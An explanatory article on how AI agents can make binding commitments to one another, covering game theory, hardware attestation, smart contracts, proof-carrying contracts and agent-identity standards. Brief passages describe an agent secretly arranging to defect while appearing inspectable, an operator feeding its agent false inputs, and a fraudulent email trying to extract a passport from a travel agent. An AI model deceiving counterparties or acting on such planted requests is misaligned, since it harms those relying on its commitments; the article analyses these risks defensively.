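# Precommitment and contracts among many AI agents

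## What a binding commitment does, and why the number of parties matters

An AI agent is a computer program, now usually built around a large language model, that takes actions towards a goal on behalf of a person or an organisation. When several agents act in the same setting, each agent's results depend partly on what the others do, and all of them can end up worse off than necessary because none can rely on the others. People and firms have long had the same problem, and use deposits, contracts, courts and reputations to deal with it. These devices prevent a party from later doing what it will then be tempted to do, or at least penalise it for doing so. A *commitment* is a restriction on one's own future choices that others can see and rely on. A *precommitment* is a commitment that a party makes before the others have chosen, in order to influence their choices.

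Economists and philosophers developed most of the theory for human bargainers, firms and states. It applies fairly directly to software because it assumes little about the parties except that they have options and prefer some outcomes to others.

### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, a game is a situation in which each agent's best action depends on what it expects the others to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates this with the difference between kicking a rock down a hill and kicking a person down it. The rock's path depends on its weight and the slope, whereas the person sees the kick coming and reacts. The agents whose choices affect the outcome are the *parties* to the game. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for one party, with higher numbers being better.

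The standard example of a game that goes badly is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties, A and B, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below, with A's first in each cell, come from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for how language models behave in such games.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
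| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better for A either way, which makes it A's *dominant* action, and by symmetry it is B's as well. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only *equilibrium*, meaning a set of strategies (plans of action, one per party) from which no party gains by deviating alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either party gains 1 by switching to defection.

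Each party needs to know only its own payoffs for this argument to hold, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out. Better information about B would therefore not lead A to cooperate. If A were certain that B would cooperate, A would defect and take 3. By contrast, if two people agree to meet at the cathedral and go to different cathedrals, a phone call solves their problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* classes that as a coordination problem, distinct from cases where the parties' interests conflict. A and B's interests do conflict, and talking does not change their payoffs.

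Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher came to the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in early 1950 through their interest in "non-cooperative" games, in which players cannot make binding agreements. They had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not defect every time. The mathematician John Nash replied that a long series of rounds is a different game from a single round, so the result did not show that defecting in a one-round game is irrational. The games in this section last one round.

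### Why fewer options can be better

An extra option does no harm to an agent acting alone, since the agent can leave it unused. In a game, an extra option can hurt the agent that has it, because the other parties respond to the agent's options as well as to the action it takes. As the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining*, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

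His example is a man who wants a house that is worth $20,000 to him and would like to pay $16,000. Saying he will go no higher achieves nothing if the seller knows what the house is worth to him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Above that price, he would gain less than $4,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather walk away. The seller can work this out too, and must choose between $16,000 and no sale. By making one of his own options worse, the buyer gains up to $4,000.

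The trick works only if the seller can see the commitment and the buyer can't undo it. Both requirements recur with AI agents. A secret bet only exposes the buyer to a loss. Schelling noticed that even a visible bet could be undone, because the seller could find the outsider and offer a modest sum to release the buyer. Bets with several people would be harder to undo, because someone would have to bring them all into the negotiation. More parties make the commitment firmer here, but in most of what follows they have the opposite effect.

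A military example is the story of Cortez burning his ships in Mexico. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this kept his soldiers from reasoning themselves into a retreat out of fear that the others would run. It also deterred the Aztecs, who could see the smoke and concluded that they should not attack a commander so sure of himself.

### Promises, commitments and contracts

It helps to define these terms precisely, because they overlap in ordinary speech and the differences between them determine whether cooperation survives in the prisoner's dilemma.

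A *prediction* is a belief about what another party will do. It binds nobody, and in the dilemma defection remains dominant even when the prediction is correct. A *promise* is a statement to another party about what one will do, and on its own it doesn't change anyone's options or payoffs either. Suppose two neighbours agree to help build each other's houses. Once the first house is built, its owner can break his promise and avoid working in return. If the neighbour foresees this, he won't help with the first house, so the promise fails before anyone breaks it.

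A promise becomes a commitment when something prevents or penalizes breaking it. Schelling used "promise" in this stronger sense, and his example was the corporation's legal "right" to be sued. Although nobody wants to be sued, a company that couldn't be would struggle to borrow money or sign contracts, because no one could hold it to its promises. He thought people often lacked a way to bind themselves. For example, a kidnapper who has lost his nerve would like to release his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly swear not to inform on him, but they may find no way to make the oath binding, however desperately they search.

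Even a firm commitment can be the wrong one. If A binds itself to cooperate whatever happens, B defects, takes 3 and leaves A with 0. The buyer's bet worked because the seller's best reply depended on what the buyer would do, but B does best by defecting whatever A does. A needs a *conditional commitment*, one that depends on what the others do or have committed to. Suppose A binds itself to cooperate if B cooperates and defect if B defects, and B sees this before moving first. B then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. The commitment changes A's behaviour only when B cooperates, because A gives up the option of defecting to take 3. A would defect against a defector anyway. Schelling concluded that it is enough for one party to be able to bind itself when the parties move in turn, but that both must be able to when they move simultaneously.

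Unlike all of these, a *contract* takes effect only when its signatories accept it. It then changes their options or payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues model it as a change to the payoffs that sums to zero across the parties, so whatever one party pays, another receives. Suppose A and B sign a contract under which a party that defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator 2. A lone defector's payoff falls from 3 to 1, and a lone cooperator's rises from 0 to 2. Each party now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so cooperation is the dominant action.

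All of this assumes that the payment is made. *Enforcement* means detecting a breach and penalizing the party responsible. Hobbes based his case for government on the need for enforcement. He argued that people who cannot trust each other's promises have reason to set up an authority that punishes promise-breaking severely enough to make keeping promises the better choice.

### Ten agents and a common pool

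The game that serves as the running example from here on has n parties. Each of n agents holds one unit, say an hour of computing time, and either keeps it or contributes it to a common pool. The pool multiplies what it receives by a factor r and pays out the result in equal shares to everyone, contributors or not. Write c_i = 1 if agent i contributes and c_i = 0 if it withholds. Agent i's payoff is then

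1 − c_i + (r/n) × (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n).

The game is a dilemma when r is larger than 1, so that each contribution creates more than it uses up, and smaller than n, so that the contributor gets back less than it gave. For example, with n = 10 and r = 3, the pool holds 30 if all ten contribute, and each agent gets 3. If none contributes, each keeps its 1.

| Other agents who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from withholding |
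|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

Withholding is better by 0.7 in every row. A contributed unit becomes three in the pool, and each agent receives a tenth of that, so the contributor gives up 1 and gets back 0.3. The other nine agents also receive 0.3 each, 2.7 in all, so the group as a whole gains 2. Each agent still withholds, and all ten end up with 1. An agent is *free-riding* when it withholds but benefits from what others contribute.

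One agent's unconditional commitment to contribute does even less here than in the two-party game. It leaves that agent with 0.3 and gives each of the others 1.3. At least four agents must contribute before contributors do better than the 1 they would each have if nobody contributed. With four contributing, each contributor gets 1.2 and each of the six free-riders gets 2.2.

Conditional commitments do better, but cooperation becomes less certain when more than one agent remains uncommitted. Suppose nine agents bind themselves to contribute if the tenth does and to withhold otherwise. The tenth gets 3 if it contributes and 1 if it withholds, so it contributes. Now suppose only eight bind themselves, to contribute if both remaining agents do and to withhold otherwise. If both contribute, they get 3 each. If only one does, it gets 0.3, when withholding would have given it 1. Each of the two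 should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do.

Tewolde and colleagues ran a three-party version of the pool with r = 1.5, where withholding gains 0.5, and gave the models no way to bind themselves. Of the six models tested, the newer ones nearly always withheld, and the oldest, GPT-4o, withheld about 80 per cent of the time. The researchers had told each model to maximise its own points, so this is better evidence that the models can find a dominant action than that they are disposed to be selfish. But agents that work for separate owners may well have similar instructions.

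Some shared projects need a fixed number of contributors and yield nothing below it. If that number is within reach and the agents know exactly how many others will contribute, an agent whose contribution would complete the number has a reason to make it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with a small electorate in which one more vote decides the result. In the ten-agent pool, no single contribution is ever decisive, which makes cooperation hard to achieve and the pool a good test of what a commitment adds.

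### What changes as parties join

The most direct effect of adding agents is to increase the temptation to withhold. In a group of n agents, each agent gains 1 − r/n for every unit it withholds. With the multiplier r fixed at 3, two agents have no dilemma, since each gets back 1.5 for every unit it puts in. With three agents, a contributor breaks even. The gain from withholding is 0.25 with four agents, 0.7 with ten and 0.97 with a hundred, even though each agent would still get back 3 per unit if everyone contributed.

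That result depends on the agents dividing the pool. If each contribution were worth 0.3 to every agent regardless of n, as a shared piece of knowledge might be, the gain from withholding would stay at 0.7. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Geoffrey Brennan and Michael Brooks argue that real public goods are closer to this second case. In their view, the incentive to defect does not depend on the number of players, but it rises with the number who already cooperate, because each further contribution adds less. So a larger group does not always increase the temptation to defect. The stronger reason to worry about group size is that larger groups have to do more work to reach and keep an agreement.

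David Hume argued in his *Treatise* (1739–40), in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the number of parties affects whether people can cooperate. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because they easily know each other's minds and each sees that the whole project stops if he fails to do his part. He thought a thousand people could not do the same, because they would find it hard to agree on such a complicated plan and harder to carry it out, while each would look for an excuse to "lay the whole burden on others".

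In Hume's meadow example, three tasks get harder as the number of parties grows. An agent weighing a commitment has to foresee how the other parties will respond to the commitment and to one another. Somebody has to get the parties to join, though each may prefer to stay out while the rest bind themselves. Somebody also has to monitor what the parties then do. This is easy with two parties, because A can infer B's action from its own payoff. With ten, an agent that receives a share of 2.7 instead of 3 can tell that one agent withheld, but not which one.

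These loads grow at different rates. Each agent that joins doubles the possible combinations of actions, from 4 with two agents to 1,024 with ten, but adds only one signature to collect and one agent to watch. Mechanisms also differ in which loads they reduce. Side payments can give an agent a reason to join, but they do not identify which agent held back. A mediator acts on behalf of the agents who delegate to it, so there are no separate actions by those agents to watch, but each agent must still decide to delegate.

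## How an AI agent can remove its own option to back out

Schelling's house buyer could still have paid more than $16,000, at a cost. Because an AI agent is software, it can sometimes make backing out impossible. Its operator can publish the program, confine it to a sealed machine, or hand the agent's money to another program that follows fixed rules.

It is easy to lose track of whom a commitment device binds. A *model instance* is one running copy of an AI model, with its own context and instructions. The *operator* is the person or firm that runs the instance and writes its instructions. The *developer* trained the model and controls its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a given text. A device can prevent the instance from backing out and still leave the operator free to switch the instance off.

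### Publishing the program

Suppose each of the ten agents in the common pool publishes a short program that contributes if the other nine have published the same program, and withholds otherwise. An agent that publishes gives up secrecy and the freedom to decide later. Game theorists have studied which outcomes such programs can sustain, but the agents first need to know that each operator will run the published program, and they can't learn that by reading it.

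Agents cannot check a language model by reading its code. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that early writers on AI safety often pictured systems elegant enough to check one another's source code. Systems produced by large-scale training look more like brains, and may stay as opaque to one another as people are. Leskelä adds that an agent could rebuild itself to be readable after arranging something in its surroundings that lets it defect, which an inspector who looked only at the agent would miss.

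Cryptography can partly substitute for reading a model's weights, because an operator can prove that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing them. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) reported that such proofs then worked for models the size of GPT-2 and made them 10 to 20 times slower to run. GPT-2 was small even in 2023, so we can infer little from this figure about the slowdown for a current model, except that such proofs were far from routine at the time.

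A proof about the program also doesn't guarantee that its inputs are honest. Sun and colleagues give the example of two cars at a junction that act on a shared signal. When the signal tells one car to proceed with caution and the other to stop, the cautious car gets a payoff of 6, but it would get 7 by driving fast. Even if each car has inspected the other's program, an owner can alter a car so that it misreads "caution" as "fast". In the pool, an operator could feed its agent a false report that one of the other nine has dropped out, and the agent would then withhold, exactly as its published program prescribes. The commitment that matters is therefore the operator's, to keep running the program and give it honest inputs.

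### Hardware that vouches for what is running

A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes its main use, *remote attestation*, in which the chip produces evidence that software alone cannot forge, showing that specific code is running unmodified inside the environment. The operator thus gives up the ability to swap programs unnoticed. Other parties can check remotely that the running program matches the published one, but they have to trust the chip's maker and its design.

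How much this is worth depends on what the chip measures. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present valid identity credentials while running a compromised model on a machine that someone has tampered with. Measuring the whole environment, including the weights, would expose that. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of this kind of hardware, describes a system called Omega that fingerprints an agent's base model, add-on weights and tools together. The agent includes the fingerprint in its messages, so others can check it before they admit the agent to shared work.

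A fingerprint of the ten-line program in the pool is enough to establish how it will act, because anyone can work out what those ten lines will do. A fingerprint of a language model is much less informative, because the same weights and instructions can lead to a contribution or a refusal, depending on what the model reads beforehand and on chance in how it generates text. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting conduct as well, by checking whether an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from the job it is authorised to do. This evidence arrives only once the agent has begun to act, so the check is closer to catching a breach than to ruling one out.

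The operator can also shut the agent down. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) raise this problem in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a catalogue of the shared systems that agents may need. It applies to any device that modifies an agent's weights so that it takes the promised action. Whether shutdown matters depends on whether the promise requires the agent to act. If the agent has promised not to undercut a price, switching it off keeps the promise. In the pool, an agent that is off has not contributed and its operator still has the unit, so attestation alone can't secure a contribution, however good the hardware is.

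### Acting through a restricted agent

A party can also appoint a delegate with narrower aims or powers than its own, which economists call strategic delegation. In Leskelä's example, a company's manager has the job of keeping it in the market regardless of profit. A rival who hopes to scare the company out then has to consider the manager's aims, which differ from the owners'. This works only if the rival already believes that the manager has those aims and that the owners won't interfere, so an AI delegate as opaque as the party that sent it doesn't make the commitment more credible.

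Restricting what the delegate can do is more promising, because nobody then has to know what it wants. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives the most developed design of this kind. The agent runs inside an "Airlock", a sealed environment with open software, and both parties use remote attestation to verify which version is running. The agent can affect the outside world only through the tools listed in the contract. With every tool call, it must supply a mathematical proof that the contract's clauses will hold throughout the call, whatever response comes back. The Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if it is correct. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard, so the search can be left to the untrusted agent.

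In one example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family. It may commit at most 2,000 euros, book only hotels rated 7 out of 10 or better, and send the passport only to the consulate. The ratings come from a model and prompt that both sides fixed at signing, and the Airlock holds the agency's 300-euro fee. In a sample session, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, which is recorded, so a second request returns the same 5. Later, a fraudulent email that appears to come from the visa office asks for the passport. The Airlock doesn't detect the fraud, but it blocks the transfer because the address is not on the list. Once the agent proves that the bookings and the visa are in place, the Airlock releases the fee, and the family cannot withhold it.

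Neither side can undo this through the agent, but both must trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does. Ciliberto and colleagues want the parties to record whether someone has proved each assumption, who is responsible for it, what reduces the risk, or that they simply accept it. The clauses may also fail to express what the parties meant. For example, a contract that requires a flight and a hotel, but not matching dates, lets the agent book a useless trip. The researchers proved the guarantees as theorems and checked them by computer, but they have not yet measured whether agents find the proofs in time or what resources this takes. They have worked out the design for one agent under one contract, but not yet for ten parties.

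The Airlock blocks forbidden actions, but it doesn't make an idle agent act. If the travel agent does nothing, the deadline passes and the family gets its escrow back. The same limit applies to the pool, where an agent can withhold its contribution by doing nothing. To commit to contributing, an agent would have to give its unit to the Airlock in advance, under a rule for transferring it to the pool.

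### Putting the assets out of reach

An AI agent can remove its own option to back out by using a *smart contract*, a program that holds assets and transfers them according to its own rules, with no agent inside it. The program runs on a blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Chan and colleagues point out that two AI agents can use a smart contract just as two people can. Agent A writes a contract that pays agent B under certain conditions, and B reads it before relying on it.

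Suppose the ten agents use a contract that accepts one unit from each until a deadline. If all ten units arrive, the contract pays them into the pool and each agent gets 3. If any is missing, the contract returns the rest and each agent still has 1. Depositing gives an agent 3 instead of 1 when the other nine deposit, and makes no difference when they don't, so no agent can lose by depositing. This is a form of *assurance contract*, the arrangement behind crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter. Switching an agent off after it has deposited doesn't affect the outcome, because the contract already holds its unit.

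The committed party is whoever owned the deposit, normally the operator, and the instance's intentions no longer matter. The operator can get the unit back only under the contract's terms, unless someone has kept the power to alter the contract's code. The main weakness is that a blockchain has little access to or control over anything outside it. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agreement about a building's condition, which a smart contract can't apply without a reliable digital source of information about the building. If the units in the pool are hours of computing time, the contract can hold a token for an hour, but the machine's owner still has to honour it.

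### What has gone wrong on working blockchains

Programs with a great deal of money at stake have used blockchain commitments for years, so the failures of these commitments are unusually well documented. Sun and colleagues collected many of them. Several of these researchers worked at the Ethereum Foundation or at Flashbots, a company that studies how transactions get ordered, and they favour the technology, which makes their list of its faults more persuasive.

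A contract that everyone can check may reveal things the parties want to keep private, such as their bids or the workings of their models. They can show the private part to an intermediary that vouches for it, but the intermediary then has an incentive to take a bribe and misreport, since no single agent has the evidence to expose it. In the example of the two cars, each expects about 4.3 per round from an honest signal. A car that always received the favourable signal would get 7, so it could pay the sender a bribe of up to 2.7 per round. Because the signal is supposed to be random, a run of favourable signals would not prove bribery.

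Whoever assembles the next batch for the ledger can also exploit the order of transactions. They can see what the other parties are about to do, simulate the result, and insert their own transaction just before or after. The profit available from this is called *maximal extractable value*. Attackers may also stop a commitment from arriving. In the ten-agent contract, delaying one deposit past the deadline cancels the agreement for everyone, and an attacker has ten deposits to target instead of two. A contract that needed only nine deposits would survive the loss of one, but an agent that saw nine deposits waiting could withhold its own and collect 3.7.

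Sun and colleagues also distinguish commitments that carry a proof of correct execution from those that rely on monitoring and penalties. In 2023 most working systems used penalties because proofs cost too much. Penalties fail when someone can gain far more from a rare breach than the penalty would take away, and the researchers cite an April 2023 incident of this kind that caused a $20 million loss.

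### Whether a model instance can commit itself

Many of the agents that meet one another will be instances of the same few models. Chan and colleagues describe an instance as having its own history, tools, memory and user, much as one program can run as several separate processes. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the identity of a model, a configured agent, a running process and the authority that a person or firm has delegated. Two deployments of the same weights count as one model, even if they behave quite differently.

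Because they share weights, ten instances with the same instructions will probably behave much alike, and each may be able to predict the others. But this doesn't bind any of them, and they can just as well all defect, as ten copies of one of the newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested probably would. Instances also won't always have the same instructions. One operator may tell its instance to help the group while another tells its own to maximise returns.

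An instance's promise to contribute is a piece of text in its context. Agents often keep no memory between sessions, as Otsuka and colleagues note, so a restarted instance may have no record of what its predecessor promised. The operator can also rewrite the instructions or run a second copy that never promised anything, and the developer can replace the weights. The instance cannot prevent any of this, even if it fully intends to keep its word.

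Technical measures against copying run into the same problem. *ERC-8380* (2026), a draft for credentials that a copied agent can't reuse, guarantees single use for each issued credential but not for each agent. The draft therefore has to forbid the program that issues credentials from reissuing the secret behind a spent one, but whoever controls that program can still break the rule.

In most cases, the operator makes the commitment. It owns the deposit and starts the attested program, and unlike an AI agent, it can be a legal person that is liable for a breach. The developer matters when the other parties rely on the weights staying the same. An operator that rents a model over the internet cannot attest to weights it never holds, so the developer would have to do so.

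This changes how to count the parties. A contributor to the discussion of *ERC-8301*, another blockchain proposal, contrasts several agents under one operator with agents whose operators don't trust each other. A single operator can settle matters among its own agents privately, without a commitment device. Ten instances under three operators are therefore closer to a three-party game than to a ten-party one.

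### What the new standards tie an agent to

In 2025 and 2026, companies and standards bodies published many proposals for agent identity and agreements. Most establish who is communicating but provide little information about what that party will do.

Otsuka and colleagues reviewed ten standards and guidance documents and rated only one, the WIMSE/SPIFFE family, as ready for production. SPIFFE gives a running process a short-lived certificate after checking details such as the software image it started from. The certificate proves that the process is a recognised one. Otsuka and colleagues say this authenticates the "container" but not the "content", which includes the model, its instructions and its next action. A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, lets an agent publish a card that describes its skills. The publisher may sign the card, but no third party verifies the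 description. A more ambitious draft, called AIMS, still had the placeholder "TODO Security" in place of a security analysis.

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a public register of agents on the Ethereum blockchain. Each agent gets a token that points to a file with the agent's name, description and addresses. The owner can transfer the token or change the file. According to the proposal's security notes, the register cannot guarantee that the advertised capabilities work or are harmless. An agent can ask outside validators to check its work, and *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) credits the proposal with putting such results on one shared record, but the checks are optional. A developer commenting on the proposal objected that the language model isn't part of the agent's signature. An operator could presumably replace the model and keep the reputation the old one had earned.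 The register itself may also change, because the version that CertiK's *The Rise of the Agent Economy, Part 2* examined is an upgradeable contract, whose code an administrator can usually replace.

IETF's *Agentic JWT Protocol* (draft, December 2025) identifies an agent by a checksum of its instructions, tools and configuration. If an operator rewrites the instructions, the checksum changes and a counterparty could notice, but the counterparty still would not know whether the model follows its instructions.

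*ERC-8001* (Bryan, 2025) is a standard for agreements. One party posts a proposed action, the others sign their acceptance, and the action can go ahead once every required signature is there. The standard leaves out bonds, privacy and rules for partial acceptance, and Bryan has since written that consensus by itself doesn't limit what an agent does. Ethereum's *ERC-8107* quotes a warning from ERC-8001 that a participant can sign conflicting proposals. One agent could therefore pledge the same unit to two pools, although it could deposit that unit only once. *ERC-8210* would add penalties by having each agent back its commitments with money from its own account.

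Payment records bind agents even less. ERC-8004 leaves payments out of its scope, but a client who rates an agent can attach proof of a payment made through x402, a payment protocol. The proof identifies the sender, the recipient and the transaction. It is good evidence that money moved, but it doesn't oblige either side to do anything further.

### How many checks ten agents need

If each of n agents inspects every other agent, they carry out n(n − 1) inspections in total, since A's inspection of B is separate from B's inspection of A. If they all rely on one registry, the registry inspects each agent once, which takes n inspections.

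| Agents | Each inspects every other | One registry inspects all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 100 |

Whenever an agent's program or instructions change, the other agents must check it again. If ten agents each make one change a day, that adds up to 90 checks a day. A computer can easily do this many by comparing fingerprints, but the task becomes infeasible if each check requires working out how a language model will behave.

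The registry saves 80 checks out of 90, but if it is careless it misleads all ten agents, whereas an agent that inspects carelessly misleads only itself. Agents also have a reason to bribe the registry. An agent falsely listed as a contributor gets 3.7 from the pool instead of 3, so it could pay up to 0.7 for the listing, and the other nine would lose 0.3 each. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified the privacy policies of websites, often without checking them. They cite evidence that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without it.

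Leskelä considers an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of the agents, which would judge whether their commitments were sincere. The agents would build it together so that none could bias it. It would have to keep growing as the agents did, and might use more resources than they gained by cooperating. Greater size may also not be enough, since researchers have mapped all 302 neurons of a nematode worm but still can't explain most of what it does.

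Agents could also trust each other through intermediaries. If A can verify B because they share components, and B can verify C because they have a common history, then A can accept B's word about C. Nine such links are enough to connect ten agents, or 18 checks if each link runs both ways. But errors accumulate. If ten agents form a single line and each link is independently reliable 95 per cent of the time, a statement passed from one end to the other is reliable only about 63 per cent of the time.

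A smart contract that holds the deposits also needs just ten checks, because each agent reads the one contract instead of inspecting the other agents. The agents then rely on code they can all examine, and on the blockchain that runs it, instead of on an organisation's diligence. By reading the contract, an agent can learn what will happen to its unit in every case, but not whether the other nine will deposit theirs.

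## The cost of foreseeing how the others will respond

With the all-or-nothing deposit contract, an agent doesn't need to predict what the other nine will do, because it cannot lose by depositing. Few commitments are this safe, and the number of responses an agent has to foresee can grow far faster than the number of agents.

### Counting the possibilities

If each of n parties has k actions, there are k^n possible outcomes. A conditional commitment can be written as a list that gives the party's own action for every combination of actions by the others. There are k^(n−1) such combinations, and the party can pick any of its k actions for each one, so the number of different lists is

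k^(k^(n−1)).

Two parties with two actions have four lists each: always cooperate, always defect, copy the other party, or do the opposite.

| Parties | Combinations of the others' actions | Conditional commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 10 | 512 | 2^512 |

The last number has 155 digits, so no computer could go through the options one by one. A single option is easy to write down, since its 512 yes-or-no entries fit in 64 bytes. But the number of entries doubles with each added party, and with forty parties a single option takes up about 69 gigabytes.

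### How structure shortens the list

In the common pool, an agent's payoff depends on how many others contribute, not which ones. An agent that ignores their identities needs only ten entries, one for each number of other contributors from 0 to 9. That leaves 2^10 = 1,024 rules, most of them strange, such as contributing when exactly two, five or seven others do. If the agents also restrict themselves to threshold rules, "contribute if at least t others do", each has 11 to choose from, from t = 0 (always contribute) to t = 10 (never contribute).

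Threshold rules also make it easy to compute the outcome of a set of commitments. The procedure starts by assuming that all ten agents contribute, removes every agent whose threshold the others don't meet, and repeats until nobody else drops out. This takes at most ten rounds. If eight agents require nine other contributors, one agent always contributes and one never does, the agent that never contributes drops out in the first round. Each of the eight then has only eight other contributors, so they drop out as well, leaving the unconditional contributor alone with 0.3. If the eight had required only eight others, nine agents would have contributed and received 2.7 each, and the agent that never contributes would have received 3.7.

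When an agent chooses its threshold, the other nine agents can have any of 11^9, or about 2.4 billion, combinations of rules. But only the number of agents using each rule matters, so there are only 92,378 distinct cases, few enough for a laptop to check.

The agents lose nothing by using such simple rules in the pool, because their contributions are identical. If one agent held half of the group's computing time, the others might want their contributions to depend on what that agent does, and a rule based only on the number of contributors couldn't do this. Each agent also needs to know that the others will keep to threshold rules, since a single complicated rule is enough to bring back the larger count.

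### Leaders and followers

The commitments so far have referred to what others do. Commitments can also refer to what others have committed to, and then the order of commitment matters. In 1934 the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described a market in which a dominant firm commits to a strategy and reveals it before a second firm chooses its own. Economists now call any such game a *Stackelberg game*, with a leader and one or more followers. The leader works out the followers' best replies to each possible commitment and picks the one that gives it the best outcome.

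Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011) use a small game in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* to illustrate the advantage of leading. The leader chooses a row, the follower chooses a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the leader and follower choose at the same time, Up is better for the leader in both columns, so the follower plays Left and the leader gets 1. If the leader commits to Down, the follower prefers Right and the leader gets 2. The leader does even better by committing to toss a fair coin between Up and Down. The follower is then indifferent between the columns, and if it breaks the tie in the leader's favour by playing Right, the leader gets 2.5 on average. Weighting the coin very slightly towards Down would remove the tie and barely reduce the leader's average payoff.

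In a *reverse Stackelberg game*, the leader commits to a rule that assigns a response to each strategy the follower might adopt. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, illustrate this with the letters that a new British prime minister writes to submarine commanders, telling them what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. A letter that orders retaliation can deter an attack. But if the enemy can read the letter and has already ordered its own submarines to strike if it calls for retaliation, the prime minister must choose between provoking an attack and leaving the country undefended. The enemy is the leader here, because its order depends on a commitment the prime minister has not yet made.

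### A contract as a cut in the game tree

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, built a general model of such commitments for parties that can all deploy smart contracts. They represent a game as a tree in which each branching point belongs to the party that moves there, each branch is a move, and each end point, or leaf, gives everyone's payoffs. If the parties know all earlier moves, we can solve the game by *backward induction*, working from the last decisions back to the first and marking what each party would choose. The result is a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, in which each party's plan is in its own interest at every point of the tree, including points that play never reaches.

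A contract cuts branches off the game tree by removing some of its owner's future moves. It must leave at least one move at every remaining decision. Contracts that cut the same branches are equivalent even if their code differs, because the other parties care only about which moves remain possible.

If B moves first and A replies in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, the game tree has seven nodes: B's decision, A's two possible decisions and four leaves. At each of its decisions, A can keep both moves, give up cooperating or give up defecting, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 possible cuts. To include A's choice of contract in the game, we add a decision for A at the top, with nine branches that each lead to a copy of the tree with a different cut. The expanded tree has 52 nodes. Backward induction on it leads to the same commitment as Schelling's reasoning, that A cooperates if and only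 if B has cooperated.

In general, a game with m nodes expands to as many as 2^O(m) nodes, where the exponent grows in proportion to m. If the ten agents in the pool moved one after another, the last would have 512 decision points, one for each combination of earlier moves, and therefore 3^512 possible cuts.

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach proved that giving one party a contract is equivalent to making it the leader in a Stackelberg game. Giving both parties contracts in a two-party game is equivalent to a reverse Stackelberg game, because the party with the top contract can cut different branches of the game tree depending on the other party's contract. Because the contracts are ordered, the parties also don't get stuck waiting for each other to finish reasoning, as programs that simulate one another can.

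The second contract matters when the leader moves before the follower. Suppose A moves first in the dilemma and B replies. A contract for A alone is useless, since B defects whatever A does. With contracts for both, A can commit to cooperate if B deploys a contract that makes it answer cooperation with cooperation, and to defect if B doesn't. B gets 2 by deploying that contract and 1 by refusing, so it agrees. To find this contract by brute force, A would have to compare 3^9 = 19,683 contracts, because B has nine possible cuts and A has three options in response to each.

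### How hard it is to find the best contract

For two contracts, Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give a much quicker algorithm, which goes through the original tree once, from the leaves up, and records which outcomes the leader can bring about. In the last example, if A cooperates and B is free to choose, B takes 3 and leaves A with 0. If A defects, B defects too and both get 1. A can use that outcome as a threat, so it can obtain any outcome that gives B more than 1. The best of these for A is mutual cooperation.

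On a game tree with m nodes and ℓ leaves, the algorithm runs in time O(mℓ), so the work grows at most in proportion to the product of m and ℓ. Here that product is only 28. Other parties can join the game as long as no more than two hold contracts. If ten agents moved in turn, each choosing between two actions, m would be 2,047 and ℓ would be 1,024, for a product of about two million. But each added agent roughly doubles the size of the tree, so even this algorithm would be impractical with thirty agents.

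The problem gets harder with more contracts or with hidden moves. Computer scientists describe this difficulty using *complexity classes*, which group problems that need similar resources as they grow. They consider an algorithm fast if its running time is at most a fixed power of the input size.

- *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes", even if finding one may be slow.
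- *Σ_k^P* contains problems with k layers of alternating choices, such as whether I have a move such that, for every move of yours, I have a further move that wins.
- *PSPACE* contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long that takes.

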